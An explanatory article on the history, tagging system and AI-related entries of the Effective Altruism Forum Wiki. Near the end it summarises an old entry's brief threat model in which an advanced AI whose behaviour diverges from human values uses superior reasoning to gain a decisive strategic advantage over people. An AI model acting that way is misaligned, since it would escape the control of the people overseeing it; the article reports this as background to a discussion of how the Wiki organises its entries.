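# The Effective Altruism Forum Wiki and its topic tags

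## What the Wiki is and why it was built inside a forum

The Effective Altruism Wiki (the Wiki) is an encyclopedia of effective altruism inside a discussion site, the Effective Altruism Forum (the Forum). Effective altruism is a movement, and a body of research, about how to help others as much as possible. The Forum's *Definition of effective altruism* takes its wording from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that describes both "an intellectual project" of working out from evidence what helps most and "a practical project" of doing it. The Wiki's entry *Centre for Effective Altruism* lists among CEA's activities a conference series, grants to local group organisers, and the running of the Forum. According to the Forum's account of itself, the site opened in 2014 with posts from an older group blog, and a rebuilt version with a dedicated team followed in 2018.

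Writing on effective altruism is scattered across blog posts, papers and social media threads. According to the EA Forum's FAQ on the Wiki, the aim is to summarise this material in one organised place, for newcomers who want the core ideas and for experienced readers who want more to read on a topic.

### Entries, tags and topic pages

An entry is the explanatory text on one subject (many sources say "article"). The entry on CEA, a typical example, has a paragraph on what the organisation does, some figures on its funding and a few links. A tag is an entry that users can attach to posts as a label, and most entries are also tags. Clicking a tag opens its topic page, which shows the entry's text above the posts that carry the tag. The *Wikis* page, for example, has two sentences on what the tag covers, a handful of links and more than two dozen posts, the oldest from 2015. If an entry is long,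 the page folds most of it behind a "read more" label so that readers can get to the posts easily.

Some topics make useful tags but poor encyclopedia entries, and others the reverse. *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum* (Gertler, 2021), in which CEA staff member Aaron Gertler announced the Wiki, gives an example of each. "EA London Update" is a useful tag because somebody may want every post in that series, but an encyclopedia entry would have nothing to explain. "Abhijit Banerjee", the name of a development economist, can have an entry but is too narrow to be a useful tag. Gertler's team therefore made it a wiki-only entry, which readers can find through the Forum's search engine and read but cannot attach to a post. Under the current FAQ, Forum staff turn down most new topics about individuals, with exceptions for people like the philosopher Peter Singer, whose name stands for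 a set of ideas that posts often discuss.

The vocabulary took a while to settle. One early commenter found it "fundamentally" confusing to present wiki pages as modified tags and asked the team to present them first as pages, with tagging as one thing a user can do with them. Gertler replied that the team had made that change over the weekend.

### The earlier wikis

The Wiki was at least the sixth attempt at a reference work of this kind. An earlier one, a general wiki, was first hosted on Wikia, a commercial site. On 20 October 2015 Eric Bruylant announced its move to EA Hub, a site with member profiles and resources for local groups. In 2020 a commenter on *Bored at home?*, a call for contributors to another wiki, spent a few hours collecting links to past efforts and listed both addresses as dead.

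The research team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) made the next attempt. *A new reference site*, dated 5 December 2016, introduced EA Concepts as a cross between a reading list, an encyclopedia and a textbook, with short articles in a branching outline and pointers to the best outside material. Readers complained that the outline hid the content behind too many clicks and gave too much room to abstract decision theory. One of them pointed out that the article on expected value wrongly cited the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem as a reason to maximise expected value. The theorem shows only that a rational agent maximises the expectation of some measure of value, which need not rise in proportion to, say, the number of lives saved, so it gives an altruist no reason to be risk-neutral about such outcomes. The article's writer agreed and revised the text, then revised it again when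 the reader found further faults. This took a lot of expert attention for one short article, and Gertler later said that CEA had given the project a lower priority and never returned to it, mostly because a near-complete list of concepts takes so much time to write and maintain. In the same 2016 discussion, a reader had suggested a hybrid of wiki and forum, something similar to an idea the team had already discussed and put off.

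*Announcing PriorityWiki* (Hurford and Davis, 2018) introduced a wiki with a narrower subject. The wiki sorted charitable interventions by cause and linked to existing research on each, and anyone could edit it without an account. Commenters immediately asked about merging it with the Cause Prioritization Wiki, a similar site that had existed since 2014 and that its host had recently revived after about two years of inactivity. One commenter wrote that projects to keep research from being forgotten tended to be forgotten themselves, because a wiki needs readers to attract writers and writers to attract readers. According to a later comment, PriorityWiki also seemed to have become a lower priority for its founders.

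A user in the December 2019 thread *Should we use wiki to improve knowledge management within the community?* explained why the writers stayed away. The user had enjoyed editing the Lithuanian Wikipedia because pageview counts, small awards and other editors showed that people noticed the work. PriorityWiki had no comments, no sign of who was reading, and no prospect of someone mentioning the page at a conference. Posts on the Forum had none of those drawbacks. This is one person's account, but it fits what happened to the other sites.

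By February 2020 Henry Stanley had set up a new wiki at eawiki.org. He imported the old general wiki, then cut many of its pages because he found little in them that he could use. *Local EA Wiki Discussion*, the notes of a planning conversation that month, records a serious discussion of building the wiki on the Forum instead. One participant doubted that this was feasible, since any major change to the Forum depended on another site's code and even users' requests for tags had not yet been met. Ben West, another participant, agreed that a separate wiki would be technically easier, but he thought the hard part was getting people to engage. He said that building on the Forum "exchanges a marketing problem for a technical one", which he thought was probably a good trade. The owner of eawiki.org eventually agreed and phased the site out in favour of the Forum's Wiki.

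### The LessWrong model

The other site was LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and artificial intelligence, whose developers were about to solve most of the technical problem. Tags reached the Forum on 1 June 2020. In *Forum update*, Gertler (2020) described them as labels, each with its own list of posts, and explained that only moderators could create new ones, to avoid separate tags for "AI alignment", "AI safety" and "AI risk".

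LessWrong then combined its tags with an encyclopedia. In September 2020, its team began moving the contents of its old companion wiki, which ran on separate software, into the tag system. Ruby's *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* lists 573 pages in three groups. Seventy-six became new tags, including "Whole Brain Emulation". Another 111, such as "Existential Risk", covered concepts that already had tags, so volunteers had to combine the two texts by hand. The remaining 386, including "Nick Bostrom" and "Friendly Artificial Intelligence", became wiki-only pages.

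Ruby gave three possible reasons why two thirds of the encyclopedia's pages made poor tags: a page's concept might not be notable enough, it might overlap heavily with another, or the page might not cover a concept at all. Ruby explained overlap most fully, arguing that tags would become less useful if every search for one turned up three to five near-identical candidates. It was better to have one tag for a cluster of ideas and let that page link to the others. An administrator could reverse the choice with a checkbox that switched a page between tag and wiki-only.

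In *Latest and greatest wiki tag updates*, the LessWrong team announced that the import was complete and chose the name "wiki-tag" for the combined page. A wiki-tag always has text and sometimes also has a list of posts. The Forum adopted this arrangement, and its FAQ credits LessWrong with the idea.

### The plan of March 2021

Gertler announced the Forum's version on 2 March 2021. Pablo Stafforini, who had edited Wikipedia for 17 years, would write the initial entries, paid by a grant. He began with about 150 single-sentence stubs, on the theory that other people would be more willing to improve a short entry than to start a new one. The team also added much of the text of EA Concepts but left out outdated material, such as articles on charity evaluators' recommendations from 2017. Where a new entry duplicated an existing tag, as "Meat Alternatives" and "Animal Product Alternatives" did,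 the team would merge the two and keep the good material from both.

Gertler gave four reasons for putting the Wiki on the Forum. One, which West also gave, was that the Forum had constant attention. Hundreds of people visited every day, and the site could prompt each of them to contribute, so even a tiny response rate might yield more volunteers than any earlier wiki had attracted. The tag pages had already drawn more than 2,000 views in each of the two preceding months.

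He also expected search engines to bring in new visitors, because the Forum shares the effectivealtruism.org domain, which ranks well for relevant terms, and the entries would have many links between them. A sceptic commenting under *Bored at home?* had said that an effective altruism wiki would never show up in search results. Using an established domain was a sensible answer to that, though in March 2021 the extra traffic was still a forecast.

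The tags supplied a third reason. Each time somebody tags a new post, the list on the topic page grows, so the page can stay useful even if nobody touches the entry. (The entry itself gains nothing from this. A page can have this month's posts underneath a paragraph that is years out of date.)

Lastly, CEA and LessWrong both employed developers who could add features and fix faults, and CEA could offer prizes for editing. Gertler pointed out that LessWrong would keep improving its wiki for its own purposes and the Forum would inherit those improvements. The Forum may have since lost that benefit, because a departing member of its team wrote in *Moving on from the EA Forum* (2026) that technical work there had mostly gone into moving to a new codebase.

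### Why not write for Wikipedia?

All four reasons favor the Forum over a new, separate wiki. They are much weaker as reasons to choose it over Wikipedia, which has far more visitors, ranks higher in search results and has a larger technical team. Wikipedia can match every advantage except the link to tagged posts. An anonymous commenter under Gertler's post asked why the effort should not go to Wikipedia instead, since it would bring more readers, more languages, a larger pool of volunteers and some exposure to opposing views.

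The difficulty is notability, Wikipedia's requirement that a subject has already received attention from independent sources. The critic called this "~90% feature, 10% bug", arguing that most of the value lies in subjects that are both relevant to effective altruism and notable, and that entries on subjects that aren't notable are the most likely to go stale. The critic also argued that anyone who wants these ideas to enter the mainstream must at some point persuade outsiders that they matter, and Wikipedia has established procedures for that.

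Another commenter, Max, offered two counterexamples, "patient philanthropy" (the case for investing money now in order to give more later) and "hinge of history" (the idea that the present is an unusually influential time). Both seemed unlikely to go stale but also unlikely to meet the standard. Stafforini confirmed that both would fail, and thought this showed that the standard was wrong for a specialist encyclopedia with a narrower audience. Max added that ideas become notable elsewhere anyway, when people publish papers, found organisations and attract press coverage, and that those people could use their own wiki in the meantime. Before starting on the Wiki, Stafforini had spent a few months writing for Wikipedia and was "pretty disappointed with the outcome". He gave no details, so it is hard to tell how far his result would hold for other editors or topics.

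Gertler's main additional argument concerned paying writers. Wikipedia's moderators had banned the top editor working for Vipul Naik, who sponsored articles on topics related to effective altruism, and had frozen the whole effort. As Gertler understood the rules, CEA would need a different site if it wanted to pay for entries. He asked whether anyone knew of a legitimate way around the rules, and the critic did not propose one. This objection was nearly decisive for this plan, which began with a paid writer. Gertler's lesser complaints were that newcomers often find Wikipedia intimidating and that its articles are long and general where a reader might want something more focused. An entry on Russia written for people in effective altruism, for example, would look nothing like an article Wikipedia could allow.

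Both sides conceded points. The critic accepted that the notability problem was greater than it had first seemed, deferred to Stafforini's experience with it, and admitted to having underrated the restrictions on paid editing. Gertler acknowledged Wikipedia's larger audience, translations and outside contributors, and withdrew an earlier remark that the two sites' features were a toss-up. Stafforini conceded the most, saying that full-time work on Wikipedia's coverage of effective altruism would be among the most valuable things a capable person could do. He disputed only whether Wikipedia was the place for a comprehensive encyclopedia of the subject. The critic still thought that easy work remained, citing "longtermism" as a notable topic that Wikipedia did not yet cover, and that a few such successes would make more obscure ideas look notable too. By then, the critic was more worried about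 whether CEA would keep paying for upkeep.

Their agreement resembles a division of labour that a commenter proposed under the PriorityWiki announcement in 2018. Standard factual material would go to Wikipedia, and a special wiki would build on it with the original research and partisan judgement that Wikipedia excludes. The commenter also saw the weakness in this plan, that readers of one wiki would seldom open the other.

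Wikipedia's volunteers have not fully solved the problem either. By 2024, the page of WikiProject Effective Altruism, a group of editors formed to improve Wikipedia's articles on the subject, carried a notice that the group was no longer working together. Any other Wikipedia editor can still work on the articles, an advantage that Forum entries lack.

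## Finding posts by topic and tagging them well

The quickest way to reach a topic page is to click one of the tags under the author's name on a post. The Forum's search box also finds topic pages by name, and the "Topics" link in the left sidebar opens a full list. The list begins with the "core topics", a small set of broad subjects such as animal welfare.

A core topic's page has two tabs, introduced in 2023 (Lizka, Phadke and Clifford, 2023, *“Community” posts have their own section, subforums are closing, and more*). The "Posts" tab uses an order called "Magic", which favours recent posts with many upvotes and suits readers who already follow the subject. The "Wiki" tab shows the entry's text above the posts that users have voted most relevant, an order that suits newcomers. Readers can change the order on either tab by clicking the grey "Sorted by" line.

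### How relevance votes set the order

Each tag on a post has a relevance score, separate from the post's karma. The *Tagging FAQ* on LessWrong, which shared its code with the Forum until recently, explains how the score is calculated. Applying a tag counts as an upvote on its relevance. Other users can then vote the relevance up or down, and the score is the sum of these votes, weighted by each voter's karma. A post has the tag as long as the score is above zero, and the topic page lists posts from the highest score to the lowest by default.

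The EA Forum's *Vote strength* entry lists the vote weights. A normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote, made by clicking and holding, is worth 1 point from a new user, 5 from a user with 500 karma and 7 from one with 2,500. The maximum is 16.

Suppose two posts have the tag "AI governance". One is an essay with 300 karma that mentions regulation in passing, and the other is an analysis of export controls with 40 karma. A user with 200 karma applied the tag to the essay (+1). A user with 1,200 karma applied it to the analysis (+2), and another with 3,000 karma gave the analysis a strong relevance upvote (+7). The analysis scores 9 and the essay 1, so the analysis comes first. If a user with 600 karma gives the essay a normal relevance downvote (−1), its score drops to 0 and it disappears from the topic page. A strong relevance downvote on the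 analysis from the same user (−5) would reduce its score to 4.

A post's rank on a tag page therefore depends on the voters' karma rather than its own. The LessWrong team explained why in *Tag Relevance Systems (Feedback Requested)*. "Meditations on Moloch", a popular essay that touches on economics, would appear near the top of an "Economics" page sorted by karma, though it is a poor introduction to the subject. An answer to *What norms about tagging should the EA Forum have?* gave an example from the Forum's "Forecasting" page, where a forecasting newsletter ranked above a more popular post about grants.

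The same LessWrong post describes weaknesses in the system. A user tagging alone can give only a small vote or a big one, so a marginal post and a solid one often get the same score. According to the post, the order would be worse than plain karma order with only a couple of voters, and at least half of all tag pages would probably attract few voters. The proposed alternative would have sorted posts into relevance levels by median vote, then by karma within each level. One commenter suggested trying the existing system for a year before adding anything else, and LessWrong kept the existing system. Switching to karma order is therefore a useful check on topic pages with few visitors.

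### Filtering the front page

The Forum's front page ranks posts by age and karma, and logged-in users can adjust the karma used to rank posts on any topic. According to *Follow and filter topics*, subscribing to a topic treats its posts as if they had 25 extra karma. "Reduce" halves their karma, and "hide" removes them from the front page. Users can also enter their own fixed bonus or penalty. A setting of −40 would lower a 60-karma post more than "reduce" does (to 20 rather than 30), but a 200-karma post less (to 160 rather than 100).

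Because of this difference, staff changed the default for "Community" posts, which discuss the effective altruism movement itself. Karma totals had risen across the site, so a fixed penalty had less and less effect, and staff replaced it with a percentage penalty. In February 2023, Lizka and colleagues moved these posts to a separate section of the front page. Only moderators and their helpers can apply or remove the "Community" tag, because the team worried that authors would try to keep their posts out of that section.

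Clicking the bell icon on any topic page turns on notifications for newly tagged posts. The Forum recommends this only for niche topics, since busy topics would generate too many notifications.

### The tree of tags

The tree of tags, an independent site described in *New tool for exploring EA Forum and LessWrong*, offers another way to browse the same posts. It starts by splitting the whole forum into two main topics. The reader picks one, the site splits that in two, and so on. Its maker wanted to help readers find good posts that get little attention once they fall off the front page. Readers can also go straight to a tag by editing the web address, and each tag's page lists the tags most closely related to it.

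Around the end of 2022, one fork in the tree separated 108 posts on AI governance, information security and the balance between offence and defence from 23 posts on transformative AI, its economics, corporate governance and the Windfall Clause. The Windfall Clause is a proposal for AI companies to share extreme profits. Many people would file it under AI governance, so a reader who took the AI governance branch would have missed relevant posts. The tree is good for browsing, but the topic page is safer for anyone who wants everything on a subject.

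### When to apply a tag

The *Tagging FAQ* advises taggers to imagine a curated list of posts for someone interested in the topic, and to include what that person would want to find. A post that barely discusses the topic, or covers it badly, doesn't need the tag.

Under the EA Forum's older draft guidelines, a tag requires a "substantive" discussion of the topic in the post or its comments. As a rough rule, the topic should be the main focus of at least one paragraph or five sentences. Under the Forum's stricter current advice, the tag should not surprise someone who has skimmed the post. A whole section on moral circle expansion (the widening of moral concern to more kinds of beings) is enough, but a couple of paragraphs buried in a long post are not, even though they would have met the draft guidelines.

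The answer about the forecasting newsletter, which replied to a user's complaint about posts with lots of irrelevant tags, recommended the opposite approach of tagging liberally and using relevance votes to filter posts. Liberal tagging makes sense on a busy topic page, where many people vote, but the stricter rule is better on a quiet one, where a loosely related post may keep its single point for years.

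Under the draft guidelines, a broad tag has to meet the same standard as any other, so a post about neglectedness doesn't automatically get the tag for the wider framework of importance, tractability and neglectedness. One user worried that this would keep a post about a single aspect of AI alignment off the main alignment page. The reply was that the rule wasn't meant to do this, and the wording changed to make that clearer. A post on one alignment technique can have both the technique's tag and the alignment tag if a reader of the alignment page would want to see it.

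Missing tags do as much harm as excess ones. *Please tag your posts* describes often spending hours hunting for search terms to find posts that their authors could have tagged in under a minute. In March 2021, *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum* reported that over 80% of posts with at least 25 karma had tags. But a post with one tag can still be missing from several other tag pages where it belongs, and its author is usually the person who knows which pages those are.

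### When to create one

By August 2020, ordinary users could create tags as well as apply them. Gertler shared LessWrong's heuristic that a new tag should have three high-quality posts, preferably by two or more authors. A tag can also be too broad to help anyone. The *Tagging FAQ* gives the example of "reductionistic models", which would fit hundreds of LessWrong posts.

The Forum has since tightened the rule. The creator of a topic must now apply it to at least three posts by different authors, none of them the creator, and the topic must be a central theme of each. The creator must also write a couple of sentences on what the topic means and how to use it, and check that nothing very similar exists. Staff vet every new topic before it becomes permanent. They often reject topics meant to introduce a new term, and they also reject labels that Forum users don't use, such as "Risk Management",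 even though many posts would technically fit.

A tag's name matters more than its description, because many people apply tags without reading the description, so the meaning drifts. The *Tagging FAQ* recommends "Emotions" over the more technical "Affect" because more people will search for it.

Users could raise uncertain cases in a public thread. In *Propose and vote on potential EA Wiki entries*, MichaelA (2020) asked users to post one idea per comment, to vote on the idea alone, and to downvote as readily as they upvoted. The bar was deliberately low, and even an idea with a "5% chance" of deserving a tag was welcome. The thread had no official backing at first, but Gertler soon gave it. It eventually grew so long that it loaded slowly, and MichaelA (2022) replaced it with *Propose and vote on potential EA Wiki articles / tags*.

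Although users voted on proposals in the 2022 thread, in practice Stafforini decided, usually quickly and usually in favour. Most proposals ended with scores between 2 and 4, which one or two voters could produce. On the morning of 11 April 2022, MichaelA proposed "Compute governance" (control of AI through the hardware it runs on) but wondered whether it overlapped too much with "Semiconductors". Stafforini created a stub that afternoon, reasoning that the field had few posts but clear limits. When another user proposed the Windfall Clause, Stafforini created the entry within hours, though he said he had no view either way.

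This depended on one person, Stafforini, who wrote in the thread in October 2022 that he no longer worked on the Wiki and believed nobody had the job of handling proposals. Lizka, from the Forum team, still followed the comments but warned of delays, and by May 2023 was approving and removing new entries in occasional batches.

Staff also merge tags that cover the same subject. Users can report these duplicates in a comment or a private message. On LessWrong, staff can also override relevance votes when they clarify a tag's meaning or split one tag into two.

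### A hard case: tags for organisations

In spring 2021, during a month-long drive to improve the Wiki, a user asked whether an organisation's tag should go on everything the organisation produced or only on updates about its work. One reply favoured tagging all official output, so that a reader could open the tag for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, sort by "top" and see a list of its best work.

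Another user wanted the tag to cover posts about the organisation as well. If a donor explains why they gave to X and Y but decided against Z, this user thought the post should have all three tags, because people who read an organisation's own posts often want to know what others think of it. The user made an exception for monthly round-ups, which gave more than ten organisations one to three paragraphs each, because they would need many tags and could clutter every organisation's page with posts that said little about it.

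Gertler disagreed. Someone interested in The Humane League, an animal charity, might want to know what it did in a given month, and the tag would save them from searching every round-up. He would leave the tag off only when a post mentioned an organisation in passing, for instance by citing it as the source of a claim.

The objector then weakened the objection to a "very very weak vote", partly because round-ups tend to get little karma and so would not appear at the top of the page. That is true when posts are sorted by karma, but in the default order a round-up moves down only if people cast relevance votes.

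The draft guidelines settled on applying an organisation's tag broadly, to all its posts, to posts its employees write in an official capacity, and to any post that discusses it substantively. Round-ups should typically have the tags too. This is reasonable for a round-up with a heading for each organisation, since readers can skip to the right part. The current no-surprise test would still exclude a post whose only paragraph on the organisation is deep in the text.

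### Where tagging goes wrong

Users sometimes can't find a tag because the menu omits it. In 2021, a user trying to tag a post couldn't find "S-risks" (risks of suffering on an astronomical scale), although the Wiki had an entry on them. The entry was wiki-only, so it didn't appear in the menu. Gertler's team had made most new entries wiki-only by default to keep the menu short, and users had to message him to change an entry's status. The Forum now rarely uses wiki-only entries, so this problem should be rarer.

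Overlap between tags is harder to prevent, even for careful users. In May 2023 Will Aldred looked through the existing tags, found none that suited a post, and created "International cooperation". A few days later Aldred noticed "International relations", decided that this tag and "Global governance" together made the new one redundant, and asked the admins to delete it.

Another problem with broad tags is that almost anything can seem to fit them. The tagging log for the EA Forum's *AI governance* topic lists 18 posts that received the tag over about eight days in March 2025. They include a study by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, of how long a task AI can complete. They also include a post called "Adaptive Composable Cognitive Core Unit (ACCCU)" and three posts on "Promethean Governance", one of which draws lessons for AI-era institutions from the Venetian doge. "Intelsat as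 a Model for International AGI Governance" plainly belongs, while a post on fine-tuning language models to deceive less looks like technical alignment work. Titles are weak evidence of quality, and the log is in order of tagging, so relevance votes may have sorted these posts well on the topic page itself. But a reader who followed the topic through notifications would have received all 18 without that sorting.

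*EA Forum Tagging System Suggestions*, an unsigned and undated critique, makes a similar complaint about job adverts under "career choice". It adds that some authors use one tag and others use twenty.

Users reported two newer problems after *EA Forum Update* (Etherington, 2026) announced on 29 June that the Forum was moving to new code. On 5 July, one user reported being unable to remove tags from drafts or published posts. A week later, another wrote that, at least on mobile, their settings for seeing less of certain topics had vanished and they could not restore them. The move is the likely cause, because the new code had already replaced the home page and the post page, where people use these features. Etherington answered several other bug reports in the thread within about a day, usually with a fix, but neither of these had a reply by 3 August, and it is unclear whether the team has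 fixed them.

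## Writing and maintaining an entry, with AI and existential risk as examples

Anyone with a Forum account can edit an entry, and admins review new entries. The EA Forum suggests starting with entries that carry "TODO" flags, which show what kind of work each one needs. Editors can also add flags. Under the older rules in the EA Forum Wiki's *Effective Altruism Wiki FAQ*, only admins can delete an entry, and the Forum team has the final say on all Wiki matters. The team hoped to try other ways of settling disputes later.

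### How to write an entry

The EA Forum Wiki's *Style Guide* is a shorter, adapted version of Wikipedia's. An entry's title should be a short, recognisable name for the subject, usually in the singular ("existential risk", not "existential risks").

The text opens with a lead section, which is a summary without subheadings. Its first sentence should define the subject and contain the title in bold, along with any alternative or former names. The body follows, with as many sections as the subject needs. The writer can then add "Further reading", "External links" and "Related entries", in that order. Terms that have their own entries should link to them, though not every few lines. Links to other websites belong only in footnotes, "Further reading" and "External links".

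Sources go in numbered footnotes. Before an edit to the EA Forum Wiki's *Style guide*, writers put the author and year in the text and the full reference in a bibliography. Contributors only have to identify a work, for example as "Ord, Precipice", and an assistant formats the reference. People who prefer to format references themselves can use Zotero, a reference manager, with the Wiki's citation style and its public library of cited works.

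The tone should be encyclopedic, without slang, jokes, or "I" and "you". Writers should make no value judgements, though they can report other people's. On a disputed question, they should summarise each view and the evidence for it without taking sides. They should not state as fact anything that a person with "reasonable epistemic standards" would dispute. This standard is hard to meet in an entry on AI risk, because well-informed people disagree about much of the subject.

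Another rule is that writers should date any statement about the present, with a phrase like "As of January 2021", so that it stays true after the facts change.

### The entries as they stand

The table compares five entries. The lengths are approximate and leave out footnotes and reading lists.

| Entry | Words | Newest work cited | Last edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | 40 | 2021 | 22 July 2022 |
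| AI governance | 80 | 2021 | 22 July 2022 |
| Artificial intelligence | 420 | 2021 | 6 August 2022 |
| Existential risk | 490 | 2022 | 5 April 2023 |
| AI safety | 210 | 2024 | 7 August 2024 |

The EA Forum Wiki's *AI alignment* entry defines its subject as "research on how to align AI systems with human or moral goals". A reader who doesn't already know what it means to align a system will learn little from this. The phrase "human or moral goals" also leaves out a dispute that is evident in the titles of two posts listed further down the page: "AI alignment with humans... but with which humans?" and "AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement".

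The only other prose is a sentence under "Evaluation", which reports that 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, puts alignment at the top of its ranking of global problems. A footnote cites the organisation's 2021 list. "Further reading" lists two conference talks from 2020, by the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah. The page ends with a link to the AI Alignment Forum and six related entries.

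The entry is this thin partly because it began as an instruction to taggers. According to the revision history of the EA Forum Wiki's *AI alignment* page, the tag was for posts about aligning AI with human interests and for discussion of whether that goal is worthwhile or achievable. Editors later turned the instruction into a definition, but added little explanation. The last of the page's 27 edits, by a user called Leo, added 16 characters and removed 40. The text was still the same in June 2026.

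The EA Forum's entry on AI governance defines the field more informatively, as the study of the norms, policies and institutions that can help humanity through the transition to a world with advanced AI. Its two examples are global coordination on regulating AI development and incentives for companies to do their research more cautiously. The section on careers is one sentence, which says that 80,000 Hours considers this work one of its most promising paths and cites sources from 2018 and 2021.

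The four works under "Further reading", which date from 2017 to 2021, are a career guide by Miles Brundage, a collection of summaries of policy resources by Jessica Cussins, a case for the field by Allan Dafoe, and a personal view by Luke Muehlhauser. The definition and the careers sentence on the EA Forum were unchanged in November 2026.

A reader who relied on this list would miss a lot, including METR's March 2025 study of task length. In May 2025, a post on the topic page asked Americans to tell their senators that they opposed "AI preemption", meaning federal law that would override state AI laws. In September 2026, the organisation Kairos announced on the Forum that it had raised $50 million to bring more talent into AI safety, which a careers section might cover.

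The EA Forum Wiki's *Existential risk* entry is much closer to an encyclopedia article. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy "the long-term potential of life". This could happen through extinction, a collapse without recovery, or a permanent failure to reach a good state. Its examples range from asteroids to unaligned AI.

The entry then gives the case for treating these risks as a moral priority. Some people find the current estimates unacceptably high. Others argue that a life in a hundred years matters as much as a life today. Since far more people may live in the future than are alive now, an existential catastrophe would prevent an enormous number of future lives as well as kill people alive today. The entry also gives two objections. People may have special responsibilities to those already alive, and the risks may be so unlikely and poorly understood that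 other work is more cost-effective.

The entry also lists twelve recommendations from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. One is to investigate making it an international crime to deliberately or recklessly impose a risk of human extinction. GreaterWrong, an alternative site for reading the Forum, leaves this list out of its copy. The entry also lists six works under "Further reading", dated from 2002 to 2022, and 15 related entries.

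In the EA Forum Wiki's *Existential risk* page, the sentences on future people and both objections come almost word for word from the *Existential risks* page of Effective Altruism Concepts, CEA's earlier reference site. The Wiki page's history lists 47 edits, including a substantial rewrite by Lizka, whose wording survived the last edit in April 2023. Lizka softened the conclusion, which had been that preserving humanity's potential is "overwhelmingly important" even if the risks are small.

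Lizka also changed "humanity's longterm potential" in the definition to the potential of "life", so the definition no longer matches its footnote, which leads to Ord's definition about humanity in his book. A better source is already in the reading list. The AI Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* page quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, which concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life" and its potential.

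### How the AI entries divide the subject

The EA Forum Wiki's *AI safety* entry defines AI safety as the study of ways to reduce the risks from AI. It divides the work into technical alignment, AI governance and AI forecasting (predicting what AI will be able to do). AI safety is therefore the parent topic of *AI alignment*. It is also the parent topic of *Artificial intelligence*, which is backwards as a classification of knowledge, since AI safety is only one part of the study of AI. The arrangement is easier to defend as a way to organize Forum posts, because people on the Forum mostly discuss AI in connection with its risks.

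The AI safety entry defines governance more narrowly than the AI governance entry does. In the first, governance means reducing AI risk. The second covers the whole transition to advanced AI, which can include questions like how to share the profits. A post on the Windfall Clause clearly fits the wider definition but fits the narrower one less well. Taggers often apply several of these topics to one post. For example, Katja Grace's essay "Let's think about slowing down AI" appears on the pages for AI safety, AI governance and existential risk.

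The *AI governance* entry was once called *Governance of artificial intelligence*, and its first sentence still gives the longer name in brackets, as the style guide recommends. The *AI risk* entry changed more. In January 2022 it was separate from *AI safety*, and in July the reading sequence *Intro to AI risk* (Lizka, 2022) still had *AI risk* as its main topic. By 2024 the old entry's address led to the *AI safety* text, so staff had evidently merged the two entries or redirected one to the other.

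In the process, newcomers lost the old entry's useful one-paragraph explanation of why advanced AI might be dangerous. According to the entry, people might find it hard to interfere with a machine that reasoned better than they did. If its behaviour then failed to reflect human values, it could use its superior reasoning to gain a decisive strategic advantage. The machine would not have to be conscious or malicious. The AI safety entry has no such explanation, only a list of five works from 2022 and 2023 on why AI might be an existential risk. It still lists "AI risk" as a related entry, though that link probably now leads back to the same page.

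AI safety is the most recently edited of the five entries and follows the style guide least closely. A section on arguments against AI safety compares the concern to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs every ordinary consideration. The source for the comparison is a tweet by the head of Replit, a coding company.

In the entry's reply, the editor cites a survey of 700 machine-learning researchers. Their median estimate was a 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", for instance human extinction, and 48% of them put the chance at 10% or more. The editor concludes that these probabilities are at least five orders of magnitude too high to count as Pascalian. Dividing 5% by 100,000 gives one in two million, so the editor assumes that only probabilities of about that size or smaller are Pascalian, but gives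 no source for this limit. Many of the researchers surveyed don't think the risk is tiny, though a sceptic could still answer that they are wrong.

The passage is one-sided and has several typos, but it is more useful than nothing because the other AI entries include no objections to the field.

The EA Forum Wiki's *Artificial intelligence* entry is the most carefully written of the AI entries. Most of it clarifies terms that writers on AI risk use inconsistently. "Human-level AI", for example, can mean a system that matches people at every intellectual capacity, or one that matches them only in aggregate, with strengths in some areas making up for weaknesses in others. According to the entry, the weaker meaning is problematic because it is unclear how to weigh one capacity against another. "Artificial general intelligence" emphasises the ability to generalise across domains, though some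 authors use it as a synonym for human-level AI.

### Global catastrophic risk or longtermism?

In 2021, the Wiki's list of cause areas had two sections on global catastrophic risks, one for AI and one for everything else. It had no section for longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. A user suggested adding one that would include the catastrophic risks. The user argued that people more often describe longtermism as a main cause area, and that it also covers work unrelated to catastrophes, such as speeding up progress. The user acknowledged, however, that people can care about catastrophic risks without being longtermists.

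Gertler saw that complication as a reason to keep the existing sections. He could say fairly confidently whether something was a global catastrophic risk, but often couldn't say whether it was "longtermist". He regarded longtermism as a value system that makes many causes look especially valuable, though people can support most of those causes without being longtermists. For example, people working on climate change or anti-ageing research often hope to help those alive today.

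He gave AI its own cluster because the Wiki had an "enormous number" of articles about it. If there had been only one, he would have put it under global catastrophic risks. This is sensible for a list that people have to scan, but it means that the separate cluster reflects how much people had written about AI rather than a view about what kind of problem AI is.

Staff have since reorganised the EA Forum Wiki's list, which now sorts projects into seven types by how they help the world. Neither AI nor longtermism is one of the types. Existential risk comes under "Mitigation of global risk factors", and "Shaping the future" is a separate type. This partly achieves what the user wanted, since long-term work that isn't about preventing disasters now has its own type.

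### The same topics on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong's *AI alignment* page has about 350 words, nearly nine times as many as the Forum's, and is much more informative. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher who wrote it, describes the field as the study of how to build advanced machine intelligences "such that running them produces good outcomes". He treats "advanced" and "good" as placeholders for ideas still under debate, and compares an AI to a rocket, which someone has to build and then point in a particular direction.

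Yudkowsky also argues that "AI safety" is a poor name, because engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety"; a bridge that stays up is what they are trying to build. The argument helps readers understand the idea, but it is advocacy and would break the Forum's style guide.

The page's last edit date on LessWrong, 17 February 2025, is misleading, because Yudkowsky (2015) had already published much the same text as *AI alignment* on Arbital, an earlier site for explanatory articles, and last updated it there in January 2017. The LessWrong page still includes the claim that no good introductory article or survey exists, and it recommends Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The Forum's AI safety entry lists a good candidate, the 2023 paper *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective* by Richard Ngo and colleagues.

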